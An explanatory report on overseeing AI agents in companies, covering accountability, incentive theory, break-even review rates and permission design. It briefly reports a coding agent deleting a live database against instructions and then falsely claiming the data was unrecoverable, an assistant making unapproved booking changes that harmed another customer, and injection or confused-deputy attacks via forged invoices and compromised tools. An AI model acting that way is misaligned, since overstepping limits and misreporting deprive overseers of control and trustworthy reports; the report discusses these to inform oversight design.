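# Stewardship and incentives for people who work with AI agents in companies

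## How work is divided between employees and semi-autonomous agents

Companies have begun to hand office work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act in other systems, for example by sending a message, paying a bill or deleting a record. It is semi-autonomous if it can take some of those actions without asking but needs a person's approval for others. The employees who used to do the work often stay on to instruct the agent, check some of its output and answer to their managers for the result. Whether this goes well depends partly on the software and partly on ordinary management questions, such as who has to answer for a mistake and what the company pays people to focus on.

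### One invoice, from instruction to result

Suppose a supplier bills a company $4,000 for 500 cartons at $8 each. The purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, also shows 500 cartons at $8. The goods receipt, which the warehouse fills in on delivery, shows 450. The company owes $3,600 but will overpay by $400 if nobody compares the three documents.

With fixed automation, a programmer writes out every step of the comparison in advance. The program reads the number from a set place on the invoice, looks up a field in the purchasing system, and pays if the two agree. It is predictable, but it keeps reading the same place even after a supplier moves the total elsewhere on the page. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in the three documents and asks whether they match. The answer may well be right, but the chatbot only produces text, so the clerk still has to write to the supplier,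 correct the amount and release the payment.

With an agent, the clerk gives an instruction such as "process this week's invoices, pay what we owe, and get my approval for anything over $5,000". The agent opens the mailbox, extracts the figures from the invoice whatever its layout, looks up the order and the receipt, and finds that 50 cartons are missing. No written rule covers what to do next. The agent might email the supplier to request a credit note (a document that cancels part of a bill), hold the invoice until the note arrives, then schedule a payment of $3,600 and file the correspondence. Because the payment is under $5,000, all of this may happen without an employee looking at it.

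*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes much the same sequence in its definition of agentic AI, as a system that interprets a goal, breaks it into steps, finds the relevant knowledge, calls on tools, monitors the intermediate results, and returns or executes an outcome within set boundaries. It is a position paper on smaller companies and has no new field data, but its definition is useful because it is based on what the system can do rather than how clever it is. The paper also describes stricter and looser arrangements. One kind of agent may only read and draft, another prepares a payment for a person to confirm, and a third completes standard cases alone and passes every deviation to an employee. The third kind would have sent the carton invoice back to the clerk, since a short delivery is a deviation.

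An agent's mistake can also affect the rest of its task. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes how one failed tool call or missed observation could derail everything an early agent did afterwards. Newer systems keep files and logs and can recover from some failures, but the survey still lists the build-up of errors over long tasks as an open problem. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have sent a wrong payment by the time anyone checks.

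Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from a Stanford University institute, found that 88% of surveyed organisations used some kind of AI in 2025, but the share that had deployed agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, as did 22% of respondents from smaller companies. These figures are closer to Stanford's than they look, because a company presumably counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in any department. When McKinsey asked about particular departments, the shares ranged from 12% in IT down to 3% in manufacturing, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reported.

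Few companies so far link AI to staff cuts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used some form of AI. Two thirds of those firms used it only to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms had AI-related decreases in employment. These results suggest that, for now, employees usually still work alongside AI, but the survey does not separate agents from other AI, so it can't show what happens when software completes tasks from end to end.

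### Doing the work, having authority, answering for it and being liable

A clerk who pays invoices by hand does the task and has authority over it, meaning that the company allows the clerk to commit its money up to some limit. The clerk is also accountable, which means having a duty to explain and answer for the outcome. Liability, the legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm, does not fall wholly on the clerk, since in most legal systems an employer is liable for much of the harm that its staff cause in the course of their work. But because one person does the work, everyone at least knows whom to ask first about a payment.

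When a company hands a task to an agent, it also hands over authority, often without anyone deciding to. Once someone in IT creates a login and sets a payment limit, the agent can spend money within those settings, whether or not the finance department has thought about them. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that every agent have its own identity, with permissions the company can revoke, and that it never run permanently under an employee's name. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. In such an organisation, the payment log may attribute an agent's payment to a clerk who never saw it.

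Accountability stays with people. An agent can explain what it did, sometimes well, but it has no job or reputation among colleagues to lose. Hron (2026) writes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human." Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which has an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to lawyers and other professionals. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), writing from management consulting, take a similar view in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*. They give the example of a procurement agent that runs a whole sourcing process against targets for cost, quality and risk, and escalates the exceptions. In their view, the employee goes from using the system to directing it and answering for it.

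Ferrazzi and Smith quote Leigh-Ann Russell, the chief information officer of the bank BNY, as saying of the bank's "digital employees" that "accountability always remains with our people". This principle usefully rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't identify which employee is accountable. If the agent pays the full $4,000 for 450 cartons, the candidates include the clerk who typed the instruction, the manager who wanted an agent, and whoever in IT set the limit at $5,000. All of them contributed to the payment, though none of them made it. Accountability can therefore fall on someone who did not control the outcome, which hardly ever happened when a clerk did the work on paper.

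A steward is responsible for an agent's purpose, limits and output over time. Companies also call this person an owner, sponsor or manager. A reviewer checks a particular piece of the agent's work. In a small team, one employee may do both, but the responsibilities are different. A reviewer can answer for not noticing that one invoice billed for more goods than arrived, but only a steward can sensibly answer for an agent that misses such errors every week.

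Liability is separate from accountability within the company. Nobody will sue over the carton invoice, because the company lost $400 of its own money, but someone still has to explain the loss. In other cases, a company may owe a customer compensation even though no employee did anything a manager would call careless.

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government telephone survey of 3,500 businesses from early 2025, found that 84% of those using AI reported at least some human input or checking of the output, and 67% reported a significant amount. However, I would not rely on those figures for agents.

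Only 7% of the AI users surveyed had adopted agentic AI, while 85% used tools that process or generate text, which a person would probably read anyway.

### The invoice example

The following team is invented, and so are its figures. It pays suppliers, and an agent does the processing.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Invoices the agent processes in a week | 1,000 |
| Share of invoices it gets wrong | 3% |
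| Cost of an error that nobody catches | $400 |
| Time for one careful check | 6 minutes |
| Cost of a reviewer's time | $50 an hour |
| Share of errors that a careful check catches | 80% |

The agent thus gets 30 invoices wrong in a week. If nobody checks anything, the errors cost 30 × $400 = $12,000. Checking every invoice takes 100 hours, or two and a half full-time employees, and costs $5,000 at $5 per check. It catches 24 of the 30 errors. The other six cost $2,400, which brings the weekly total to $7,400. On these numbers, full checking saves the company $4,600 a week compared with no checking.

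If 3% of an agent's outputs contain an error and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 2.4% of checks will find one, or about one check in 42. At six minutes per check, a reviewer does a little over four hours of careful work for every error found. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 97% of the time. Unless the company records more than the click on "approve", its log will look the same for unread approvals as for careful ones.

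### Why a reviewer would take care

The reviewer's situation is an example of what economists call moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost and cannot see the effort. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park a little carelessly because the insurer pays for the scratches and can't see how the driver parks. In the invoice team, the reviewer has to do six minutes of tedious work, but the $400 at stake is the company's. Despite the word "moral", this doesn't require dishonesty. An honest reviewer may take less care late on a Friday when the last 40 invoices were fine.

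Agency theory is the general treatment of such cases, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) is a classic statement of it. One party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Their interests diverge to some degree, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Nor can the principal infer it from results, because results also depend on luck. In the example, a batch of 100 invoices contains three errors on average, but about one batch in twenty contains none, and even the most careful reviewer would spend ten hours on that batch without finding an error.

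Agency theory's remedies are monitoring and pay that depends on results. Monitoring takes up other people's time. Results-based pay makes employees' income depend on luck as well as effort, so cautious employees will want a higher wage in return. Jensen and Meckling therefore expected some loss to remain even after the principal has spent as much on control as is worth spending.

In agency theory, an "agent" is a person, in our case the reviewer. This report continues to use "agent" for the software and calls the people employees and employers. A company has to motivate its people, for example with a bonus that influences the employee who decides whether to open the invoice. An AI agent draws no salary and can't be promoted. Developers instead shape its behaviour through training, and a steward does so through instructions and permissions.

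James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson set out the main alternative to agency theory in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). They thought agency theory described some people well and others badly. Someone who identifies with an organisation takes its successes and failures personally, and gets more satisfaction from serving its aims than from serving themselves at its expense. Such a person needs discretion and trust, and close control gets in the way and may damage a relationship that was working.

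Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson treated agency or stewardship as a choice that both employer and manager make. If both behave as agency theory expects, they limit potential losses. If both choose stewardship, they get the best performance available. If they choose differently, a self-interested manager exploits a trusting employer, or a controlling employer leaves a devoted manager frustrated and feeling betrayed.

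The two theories lead to different advice for the invoice team. An employer who follows agency theory would have someone re-check a sample of approved invoices and tie part of the reviewers' pay to what the check found. An employer who follows stewardship theory would let the reviewers decide which invoices deserve a careful look, give them the power to stop the agent, and then mostly leave them alone. Which advice suits the team depends on what the reviewers are like and how they see the company, which an employer can't observe directly. The 1997 paper was a work of theory about senior managers, so whether it applies to a clerk who checks a machine's invoices is an empirical question. Calling someone a steward also does not give them the motives that Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson had in mind.

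### Paying for the part that is easy to count

Even an employer who is confident in agency theory can do harm with a bonus. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. In the invoice team, the number of invoices a reviewer clears is easy to count, but care is hard to measure because errors that nobody finds don't appear in the figures.

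In a simple version of the model, an employee divides effort between a measured part of the job, t₁, and an unmeasured part, t₂. The employee earns a fixed wage plus a bonus b for each unit of t₁, and the strain of the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Moving an hour from the unmeasured part to the measured part then raises pay without adding strain, so with any bonus above zero the employee puts all their effort into the measured part. With b = 0, the employee has no reason to prefer either part and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. If the company cannot do without the unmeasured part, the best bonus is therefore zero. This is true even if the employee doesn't mind risk, so the problem is separate from the one about luck.

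The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. It also assumes that effort is perfectly interchangeable, which is too strong, since many people would dislike approving invoices they hadn't read, whatever it paid. A less extreme assumption makes the effect weaker but doesn't change its direction.

A small bonus could do a lot of damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company pays reviewers an extra 20 cents for each invoice they clear, and that a one-minute glance catches 10% of errors while a careful check catches 80%. A careful reviewer clears ten invoices an hour and earns an extra $2. A reviewer who glances clears 60 and earns an extra $12. For each invoice, the glance saves the company about $4.17 of working time but adds $8.40 in expected losses from missed errors. Yet in the weekly report, a reviewer who switches to glancing appears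 six times as productive. Targets for how much employees use AI can be gamed in the same way, because it is easier to count queries than to judge whether they were useful.

Another remedy Holmström and Milgrom considered is to give the parts of the work that are easy to measure to one person and the parts that are hard to measure to another. A company that brings in an agent does something similar, probably without meaning to. The agent does the processing, which is easy to count, and the employees keep the checking and the judgement. If the company still pays the team by the number of invoices cleared, it is now largely paying them for the agent's speed.

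## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

Before a company can pay anyone for checking an agent's work, it has to decide which of the agent's actions people should check. The clerk in the invoice example asked to approve anything over $5,000. That limit may be sensible, but it doesn't depend on how often the agent is wrong or whether the company could get its money back. It also covers only payments, and the agent can take many other actions.

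### From a list of actions to four levels

The procedure starts with a list of everything the agent could do with the access it has, which is usually longer than the list of what people expect it to do. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Jonny Holmström (2026), an information systems professor (not the economist Bengt Holmström of the previous section), advises companies to treat reading, drafting, sending messages, changing records, approving exceptions and committing money as separate decisions. These actions are often available on the same screen. If an agent drafts replies in a window that has a "send" button, a small settings change lets it send them too. Holmström argues that evidence of an agent's skill doesn't settle whether the company should let its output take effect.

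Someone then rates each action on the cost of an error, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon it would show. The ratings lead to one of four levels. The agent may act alone, act and report afterwards, or ask first and wait for approval. At the fourth level it may never take the action, which stays with employees. For the invoice team, the result might look like this:

| Action | Cost of an error | Can anyone reverse it? | When would it show? | Level |
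|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or receipt | Almost none | Nothing to reverse | – | Act alone |
| Ask a known supplier for a credit note | Some embarrassment | No, but an apology is easy | Within days | Act alone |
| Hold an invoice that doesn't match | A late fee, an annoyed supplier | Yes, by releasing it | When the supplier complains | Act and report |
| Pay under $5,000 to the account on file | About $400 | Usually, as credit on a later bill | Perhaps never | Depends on the error rate |
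| Pay $5,000 or more | Up to $20,000 | Sometimes | Perhaps never | Ask first |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment | Rarely | Weeks later | Never |

How quickly people notice an error matters because they can't reverse a mistake they don't know about. A supplier who receives $400 too much may not mention it. The longer the error goes unnoticed, the more time the agent has to repeat it.

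*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because a company can recover from a reversible error. It adds criteria that the table leaves out, such as the time available. If a bank has two seconds to block a suspicious card payment, nobody has time to approve the decision, so the bank must either let the software act or not automate the decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A wrong payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

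*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, decided which of its own IT requests an agent could handle. Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer looks at a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study shows that a company can sort its work this way, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether Dayos sorted its requests correctly.

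The right level of autonomy for an agent may be well below what it could manage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an industrial system that could carry out actions but only makes recommendations. Nobody can check its outputs against an independent source, and an engineer can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed down a well.

### Why an undo button is not enough

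Reversibility is hard to rate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse. Its suggested levels of authority are close to the four here. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone saved the earlier state, the agent or its user has the right to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message that an outsider has read therefore doesn't qualify, even if it is later deleted.

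The researchers also tested some undo procedures. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work, in all four versions of the test. A more careful merge kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. These tests were small and artificial, but they show that returning a file to exactly how it was before the agent acted can erase work done since.

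The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates 536 software tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect, for example whether an outsider might see a change. A company should expect two sensible managers to rate the same action differently, and should write down the reasons.

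Classifying actions by reversibility alone would also put some minor ones in the strictest class. Even a polite request to a supplier for a credit note would belong there, because nobody can recall the email. Waghmare and Sufi accept that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. Payments are harder to judge. IMDA lists them among irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out letting the invoice team's agent make any payments.

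A list that considers each action separately can also miss a dangerous combination. Reading a confidential contract is harmless, and so is sending an ordinary email, but an agent that does both might send the contract. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that, once an agent had read data, required approval before it sent anything to a destination not on an approved list. The rule would have stopped the action in all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule based on reading and writing would have stopped it in 18. The stricter rule caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In harmless runs, it required almost the same number of approvals as the simpler rule (1,904 against 1,895).

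### Making the software enforce the level

If the level exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may not follow it. The consultancy Bain describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions. It then falsely told the developer that nobody could restore the data. IMDA recommends using access controls to make a forbidden tool unavailable, rather than prompts that tell the agent not to use it. In the invoice team, the payment system should refuse any unapproved payment of $5,000 or more, and the agent's login should not have permission to edit bank details.

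*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company of 11 agents with this kind of control built in. Each agent sees only the business tools that belong to its role, and each system also requires a token that identifies the agent. If an agent still constructs a call to another department's system, the server rejects it, so the control doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

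A company that limits each action an agent takes also needs to limit the total. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a week and may pay just under $5,000 on each could spend almost $5 million a week without asking anyone. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer systems, proposes limits on how much an agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a given period. It also ties each approval to one exact action and gives it an expiry time. If a manager approves $3,600 for the carton invoice, the agent can't use that approval for a different payment or after it expires.

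The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it work under a clerk's login, but this gives it all of the clerk's access. After ten years in a company, a clerk may be able to open the payroll folder and change suppliers' bank details. The company has relied on the clerk's good sense not to misuse that access. An agent may lack that sense, and it works much faster. It can also be manipulated through the documents it reads. If a forged invoice includes the line "our bank details have changed, please update your records", an experienced clerk will phone the supplier, but an agent might treat the line as an instruction.

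IMDA therefore limits the agent to the user's rights, and recommends giving it only the access its task needs. The limit matters because an agent can have more access than the person instructing it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a software-update agent broad access to its computers. An employee outside the IT team asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up" the security logs. The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow but the employee's do not.

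Another scenario in the same guidance is closer to the invoice team's case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them. Giving the agent a separate identity, as Koch and Wellbrock also recommended, makes such actions easier to trace, and checking its permissions at every action makes them harder to carry out.

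### The error rate at which checking breaks even

The table left only the level for payments under $5,000 undecided. If the agent must ask first, a reviewer checks every invoice before the agent pays it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong.

Let *c* be the cost of one check, *s* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an error nobody catches, and *q* the agent's error rate. A check always costs *c*. It prevents a loss only if the output contains an error and the reviewer notices it, so on average it saves *q* × *s* × *L*. Checking pays when this is more than *c*, which means when

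*q* > *c* / (*s* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. With the invoice team's figures, it is 5 / (0.8 × 400), or about 1.6%. Weekly costs for 1,000 invoices are then as follows:

| Agent's error rate | Cost without review | Cost with full review (checks + missed errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $12,000 | $5,000 + $2,400 = $7,400 |
| 1.56% (break-even) | $6,250 | $5,000 + $1,250 = $6,250 |
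| 0.5% | $2,000 | $5,000 + $400 = $5,400 |

Full review takes 100 hours a week in every row. It covers its cost at a 3% error rate, as before, but loses the company $3,400 at 0.5%. The team should ask for approval of every payment at the 3% rate, and let the agent act and report at the 0.5% rate.

The break-even rate depends heavily on how much an error costs. If an error costs $20,000, the rate falls to 5 / (0.8 × 20,000), about 0.03%, or one invoice in 3,200. It makes sense to review such invoices even if the agent rarely gets one wrong.

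Companies often don't know what an error costs, but they can use the formula to calculate how much it would have to cost for checking to save money. At a 3% error rate, an error would have to cost more than 5 / (0.8 × 0.03), or about $208. At 0.5%, the threshold is $1,250. A finance manager who doesn't know whether a typical error costs $300 or $500 may still be confident that it costs more than $208.

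*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a break-even error rate for a reviewer who can choose how long to look at a draft. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, and repairing it takes ten. A missed error takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later, so catching it saves 590 minutes after the repair. A short look is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by those 590 minutes, is more than the five minutes needed to find one. The break-even rate is therefore 5/590, about 0.85%.

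Above the break-even rate, a reviewer who balances these costs correctly lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, however good or bad the agent is. When the agent improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the agent becomes good enough to leave unchecked, or when checking becomes easier. The exact result depends on a particular assumption about how quickly people find errors, but it is a good reason not to assume that a better agent will mean fewer mistakes in the company's accounts.

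Lijo also works out what happens when the reviewer misjudges the agent's error rate. Suppose the agent is wrong often enough that the reviewer should check carefully, but the reviewer believes it is ten times more reliable than it is. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the company loses about 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If the reviewer instead believes the agent is ten times less reliable than it is, the loss is only about seven minutes.

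In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The instructions also told the model what checks and errors cost, so the experiment is weak evidence of how clerks behave. It does show that a reviewer who gets the arithmetic right can still let many errors through if the estimated error rate is wrong.

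### How many clean checks justify ending review

The team has to estimate the agent's error rate from invoices that somebody has checked carefully. Suppose the rate were exactly at break-even, 1.56%. Each invoice would have a 98.44% chance of being correct, and the chance that *k* invoices in a row are all correct would be 0.9844^*k*, which falls below 5% at 191 invoices. If the team checks that many and finds no errors, then either the agent's error rate is below break-even or the team has seen a result that had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

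In general, the team needs enough clean checks, *k*, that (1 − *q*)^*k* is at most 0.05. For small error rates, *k* is about 3/*q*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Medical statisticians have long used this shortcut, and Lijo's contribution is to apply it to the break-even rate. The invoice team needs about 190 clean checks, which is 3 divided by 1.56%. In Lijo's example, the number is 352.

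At six minutes each, 191 checks take about 19 hours. That is modest, since the team is already reviewing everything and the checks could free 100 hours a week. For the invoices where an error costs $20,000, the same rule requires about 9,600 clean checks. If ten such invoices arrive each week, that would take over 18 years, so in practice the team will keep reviewing them.

The rule is hard to meet even for good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has only about a 38% chance of getting 191 invoices right in a row. One error therefore doesn't prove that the agent is bad. The team could instead plan a larger test, since about 300 checks with at most one error give the same level of confidence.

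The team needs to choose the sample before it looks at the results, and it shouldn't restart the count after every error and wait for a clean run. An agent with a 3% error rate would be very unlikely to pass a single test of 191 invoices. But if the team checks 1,000 invoices a week and restarts after each error, the same agent will produce a clean run of 191 after about 11 weeks on average.

The calculation also assumes that the checks find every error. If they catch only 80%, as in the invoice example, the team needs about 240 clean checks rather than 191. Tired reviewers will catch fewer, so their clean record will reflect their inattention more than the agent's accuracy.

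The checked cases must also be reasonably independent. If 150 of the 191 invoices come from one supplier who always uses the same layout, checking them is closer to repeating one test 150 times. Lijo ran into this problem with an AI model that wrote 140 briefs without an error. That would put its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were independent, but they drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so Lijo calls the count generous. A random sample across suppliers and weeks is better than the first 191 invoices in the queue.

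An agent's clean record applies only to the kind of task the team tested. Jonny Holmström warns that success at one step of a process is weak evidence about the next, even when the two look alike to the people involved. An agent that handles domestic carton invoices perfectly may still misread a freight bill in a foreign currency. The record also applies only to the agent as it was during the test, and the agent may have changed by next month.

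### Expiry and renewal

An agent can change without anyone in the finance department doing anything. The supplier may replace the version of the AI model the agent runs on, or someone in IT may connect the agent to a new database. Bain notes that such changes sometimes come without warning. After a significant change, the 191 clean checks are evidence about the old system rather than the one now in use.

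Holmström proposes a written record, which he calls a delegation contract, for each process in which an agent can act. The record, which is not a legal contract, lists what the agent may and may not do, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, who can suspend it, and the date of the next review. Events such as a new model, changed instructions, a new data source, a change in company policy, an incident, or a shift in how often employees overrule the agent should trigger an earlier review. Each move to a higher level requires a new decision and its own evidence.

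An agent's authority can also expire by default. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If nobody renews the credential, the agent can't run the next payroll, which is safer than the usual failure, where an agent keeps a permission because nobody remembered to withdraw it.

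Renewal doesn't have to take much time. If the invoice team repeated its 191 checks every month, it would spend 19 hours on them, compared with more than 400 on full review. The agent should go back to asking first while the new checks are under way. Between renewals, the team could check a random 50 invoices a week, which takes five hours. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, reviewers would find two errors a week instead of one about every five weeks. They would notice the change fairly soon, but the agent would already have made some wrong payments.

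### What the break-even rate leaves out

The team should calculate a separate break-even rate for each class of invoice, because the formula uses an average loss and a few invoices may carry much larger losses than the rest. Suppose an error costs $20,000 on ten of the team's 1,000 weekly invoices and about $202 on each of the others. The average loss is still $400. At a 3% error rate, reviewing only the ten large invoices takes one hour, costs $50 and prevents an expected loss of $4,800. Reviewing the other 990 costs $4,950 and also prevents about $4,800. The team would therefore be about $150 a week better off reviewing only the ten than reviewing all 1,000, and would spend 99 fewer hours on review.

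Rare losses are also hard to anticipate. With no review and an error rate of 0.5%, a $20,000 error would occur about once in 20 weeks, so a manager might easily conclude after three months without one that the agent is safe. The formula also treats one loss of $20,000 as no worse than 50 losses of $400. That may be reasonable for a large company, but large enough losses in a single week could put a small one out of business.

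Errors often come in groups. If a supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent may misread every invoice from that supplier until someone notices. An average of five errors a week could mean nine perfect weeks followed by one with 50 errors, and checks during the perfect weeks would give no warning. Mistakes also spread to later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure and the company then orders far too much or too little. A second AI system helps as a checker only if it makes different mistakes, and two systems built on the same model may both misread the new layout. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends measuring how independent the checker's errors are from the agent's.

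Fraud also makes the calculation unreliable, because a fraudster picks cases the agent is likely to get wrong. An agent with an excellent record on honest invoices may still pay the first forged one made to fool it. No number of clean checks on ordinary invoices rules this out, so the table marks changing bank details as "never", whatever the agent's error rate.

Finally, the formula counts only the company's own loss, so it leaves out harm to other people. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The user got what they had asked for, but according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse it.

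The invoice agent could do something similar by wrongly holding a $3,600 bill for a month. The company loses nothing and keeps its cash for longer, so the formula gives no reason to check, but the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. The company can add an estimate of such harm to the cost of an error, or it can require a person's approval before the agent holds a small supplier's invoice beyond its due date.

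## Appointing a steward for an agent's work

The steward's job is to choose an agent's level of autonomy, read the results of the checks, and decide whether to renew its authority. Most companies have several plausible candidates, but none has both full knowledge of the work and full control of the software.

### Four candidates

For the invoice team's agent, the choice might look like this:

| Candidate | What they know | What they can change |
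|---|---|---|
| A clerk who uses the agent | What a correct invoice looks like, which suppliers are difficult | Their own instructions to the agent |
| The head of accounts payable | What the process is for, what an error costs | Payment rules, reviewers' time, whether to use the agent at all |
| The team that built the agent | How it works, what it has access to | The model, the built-in instructions, the connected tools |
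| A central AI office | What has gone wrong with the company's other agents | Company-wide standards, which products departments may buy |

The clerk will often notice a problem first, and is the easiest person to name as steward because they typed the instruction. When an agent only assists, McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes the user responsible for the output and someone else responsible for how the agent was built and tuned. McKinsey expects the two responsibilities to merge once agents lead the work. Separating them suits an agent that drafts an email for the clerk to send. It suits the invoice agent badly, because the clerk can't lower the payment limit or reverse an update to the model. If four clerks share the agent, each sees about a quarter of its work, and all four may miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone who saw all of it.

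The builders can repair the agent, but they may not know that a certain supplier always delivers the last 50 cartons a day late. They can tell whether the agent ran as designed, but that doesn't establish whether it should have paid. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that non-technical decision-makers often want to place the liability on a company's technical staff. If that happens, the finance department has less reason to check what the agent is doing to the department's accounts. The builders may also move to another project or work for an outside vendor.

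A central AI office sees many agents and can notice when two departments make the same mistake. McKinsey describes such a role, usually in IT, for keeping agents to common standards and avoiding duplicates. But the office isn't involved in the daily work, so it would probably learn about the carton invoice from a line in a quarterly report, if at all.

That leaves the head of accounts payable, who is the best default. This person knows what an overpayment costs and can move reviewers from one task to another. The arrangement fails when the head is too busy to look and signs whatever arrives. It can also fail through a conflict of interest if the head promised that the agent would save two salaries, because stopping it means admitting that the savings haven't come. The agent also depends on departments the head doesn't control. If the warehouse fills in its receipts carelessly, for example,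 the agent will hold up correct invoices.

In SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), Dux Raymond Sy, an executive at the software company AvePoint, argues that the steward must be one named individual whom the company can call at two in the morning, rather than a team or a shared inbox. Sy also wants the company to name a reviewer who samples the agent's output on a schedule, an approver for high-stakes actions, and an escalation lead who can shut the agent down. Sy considers an agent configured but not governed if the company can't fill in all four names. This is opinion rather than research, but trying to name all four takes ten minutes and may well show that a role is unfilled.

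### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft Entra

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage logins and permissions. Its Agent ID product gives each agent its own identity, and Microsoft links up to three kinds of people to that identity. An owner handles the technical side, such as credentials and configuration. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy. Microsoft's sponsor is therefore the closest to a steward, whereas Sy calls the steward the owner.

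Every agent identity must have a sponsor when someone creates it, but owners and managers are optional. A sponsor can disable the agent, change its sponsors, and delete it, though an owner can reverse the deletion. A sponsor can also request access for the agent, giving a business reason, and may decide during a security incident whether the agent's behaviour was expected. But a sponsor can't edit the agent's settings or credentials. Microsoft's documentation says in one passage that a sponsor can turn a disabled agent back on and in another that only an owner can, so a company should test this before an emergency.

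This separation makes sense because the head of accounts payable doesn't need to handle the agent's credentials, and an attacker who steals the head's password gains less. The drawback is that the sponsor can stop the agent but can't correct it. Since owners are optional, an agent might have someone to switch it off but only the company's general administrators to repair it.

Managers have even less power. They see the agent listed among those who report to them and can request access for its user account, but they can't change or delete it. The listing may do some harm, since Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) found in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that calling an AI system an employee shifted accountability from people to the AI.

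Making the sponsor mandatory ensures that the field is filled, but the sponsor may not know about the role or care about it. If an employee creates an agent through an application and specifies no sponsor, the system makes that employee the sponsor. A clerk who was trying out a new tool could thus become responsible for the agent. Microsoft exempts administrators from this default to avoid burdening them with every agent they set up. An outside guest with an account can be a sponsor, and so can a group, whose members all have the sponsor's rights. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups.

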